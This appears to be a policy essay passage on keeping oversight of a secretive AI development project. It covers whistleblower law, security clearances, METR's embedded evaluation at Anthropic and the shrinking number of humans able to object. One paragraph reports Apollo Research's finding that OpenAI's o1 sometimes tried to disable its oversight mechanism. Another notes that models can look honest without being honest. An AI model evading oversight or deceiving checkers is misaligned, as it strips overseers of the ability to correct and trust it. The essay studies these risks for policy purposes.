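Current law would leave large gaps in whistleblower protection. It protects many government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but experts disagree so much about AI that an employee might struggle to prove the danger was specific. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Nobody has yet tested whether the existing statutes cover internal dissent channels.

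Clearances would give managers another way to punish a critic, since a researcher who lost one could no longer enter the building. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but a revocation is hard to challenge because in 1988 the Supreme Court sharply limited outside review of clearance decisions. The researcher's complaint would usually go to an inspector general.

Aschenbrenner criticized OpenAI's security in a memo, lost his job and published the essays in *Situational Awareness* two months later. If he had worked on a classified government project, officials would have reviewed the essays before publication and could have removed anything they considered secret.

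### What outside critics find

Outside researchers often catch errors because they have no stake in the answer. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the small sample, the broad questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and pointed to earlier research in which people had misjudged how much AI was helping them. A good reviewer in any field would find ordinary faults like these, but would need access to the survey to do so.

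Other groups test the models themselves. Apollo Research, for example, found that OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to switch off a mechanism for overseeing it. When such findings are published, other researchers can repeat the test on a different model or show that the first group misread the result. This checking matters more in safety research than in most engineering, because a superficial fix can make a model look honest without making it honest.

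If development moved into a compound, outsiders could still study older models, and the project could publish safety methods that didn't help rivals. But outsiders couldn't test whether those methods worked on the newest models, where failure would matter most. If the project also stopped selling access to its models, customers couldn't find faults in them either.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

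A closed project could keep some of this scrutiny by bringing a few critics inside. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work on those terms. The team's six members have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

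Anthropic gives the same reasons for secrecy that the people running a compound would. It says that some of its information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

METR tested this arrangement when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

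Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and its redactions kept outsiders from checking METR's central estimate. However, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew roughly how much they were taking on trust.

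METR's evaluators also compared what Anthropic told the public with what it told them. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

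This scrutiny is useful, and nobody outside the company could have provided it, but it falls far short of control. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives them. METR discloses the social ties. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR can't stop a training run or compel an answer.

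A government could fix that weakness by writing the evaluators' powers into law, but it would also create a new one. Evaluators who published classified information could go to prison, whereas those who publish something Anthropic wants removed risk losing their access. At a minimum, the law would have to let evaluators tell Congress everything and tell the public when information was missing. Their pay and clearances should not depend on the project's managers.

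### Fewer people to object

All these channels start with a person who notices a mistake or abuse and is willing to report it. The machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch has pointed out that an automated laboratory would have fewer people able to object. A researcher who spoke to the Harrises worried that the same trend at OpenAI might one day leave only the company's president, Greg Brockman, knowing about the most advanced work.

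Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that if AI made research thirty times faster, people might have to spend thirty times as many hours checking it. She would therefore set a hard limit on how much AI could speed up the project. Leaders could instead have AI systems check one another, but they would need some way to know that the checkers were honest. They could also replace a checker that kept raising objections without anyone resigning in protest.

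Every laboratory still needs people to judge which results to believe, because AI cannot yet do this alone. But Szilard could collect 70 signatures for his petition in Chicago because the Manhattan Project employed hundreds of scientists there. If AI let 60 researchers do the work of 300, a leader determined to go ahead with a dangerous training run would have far fewer people to persuade or remove.
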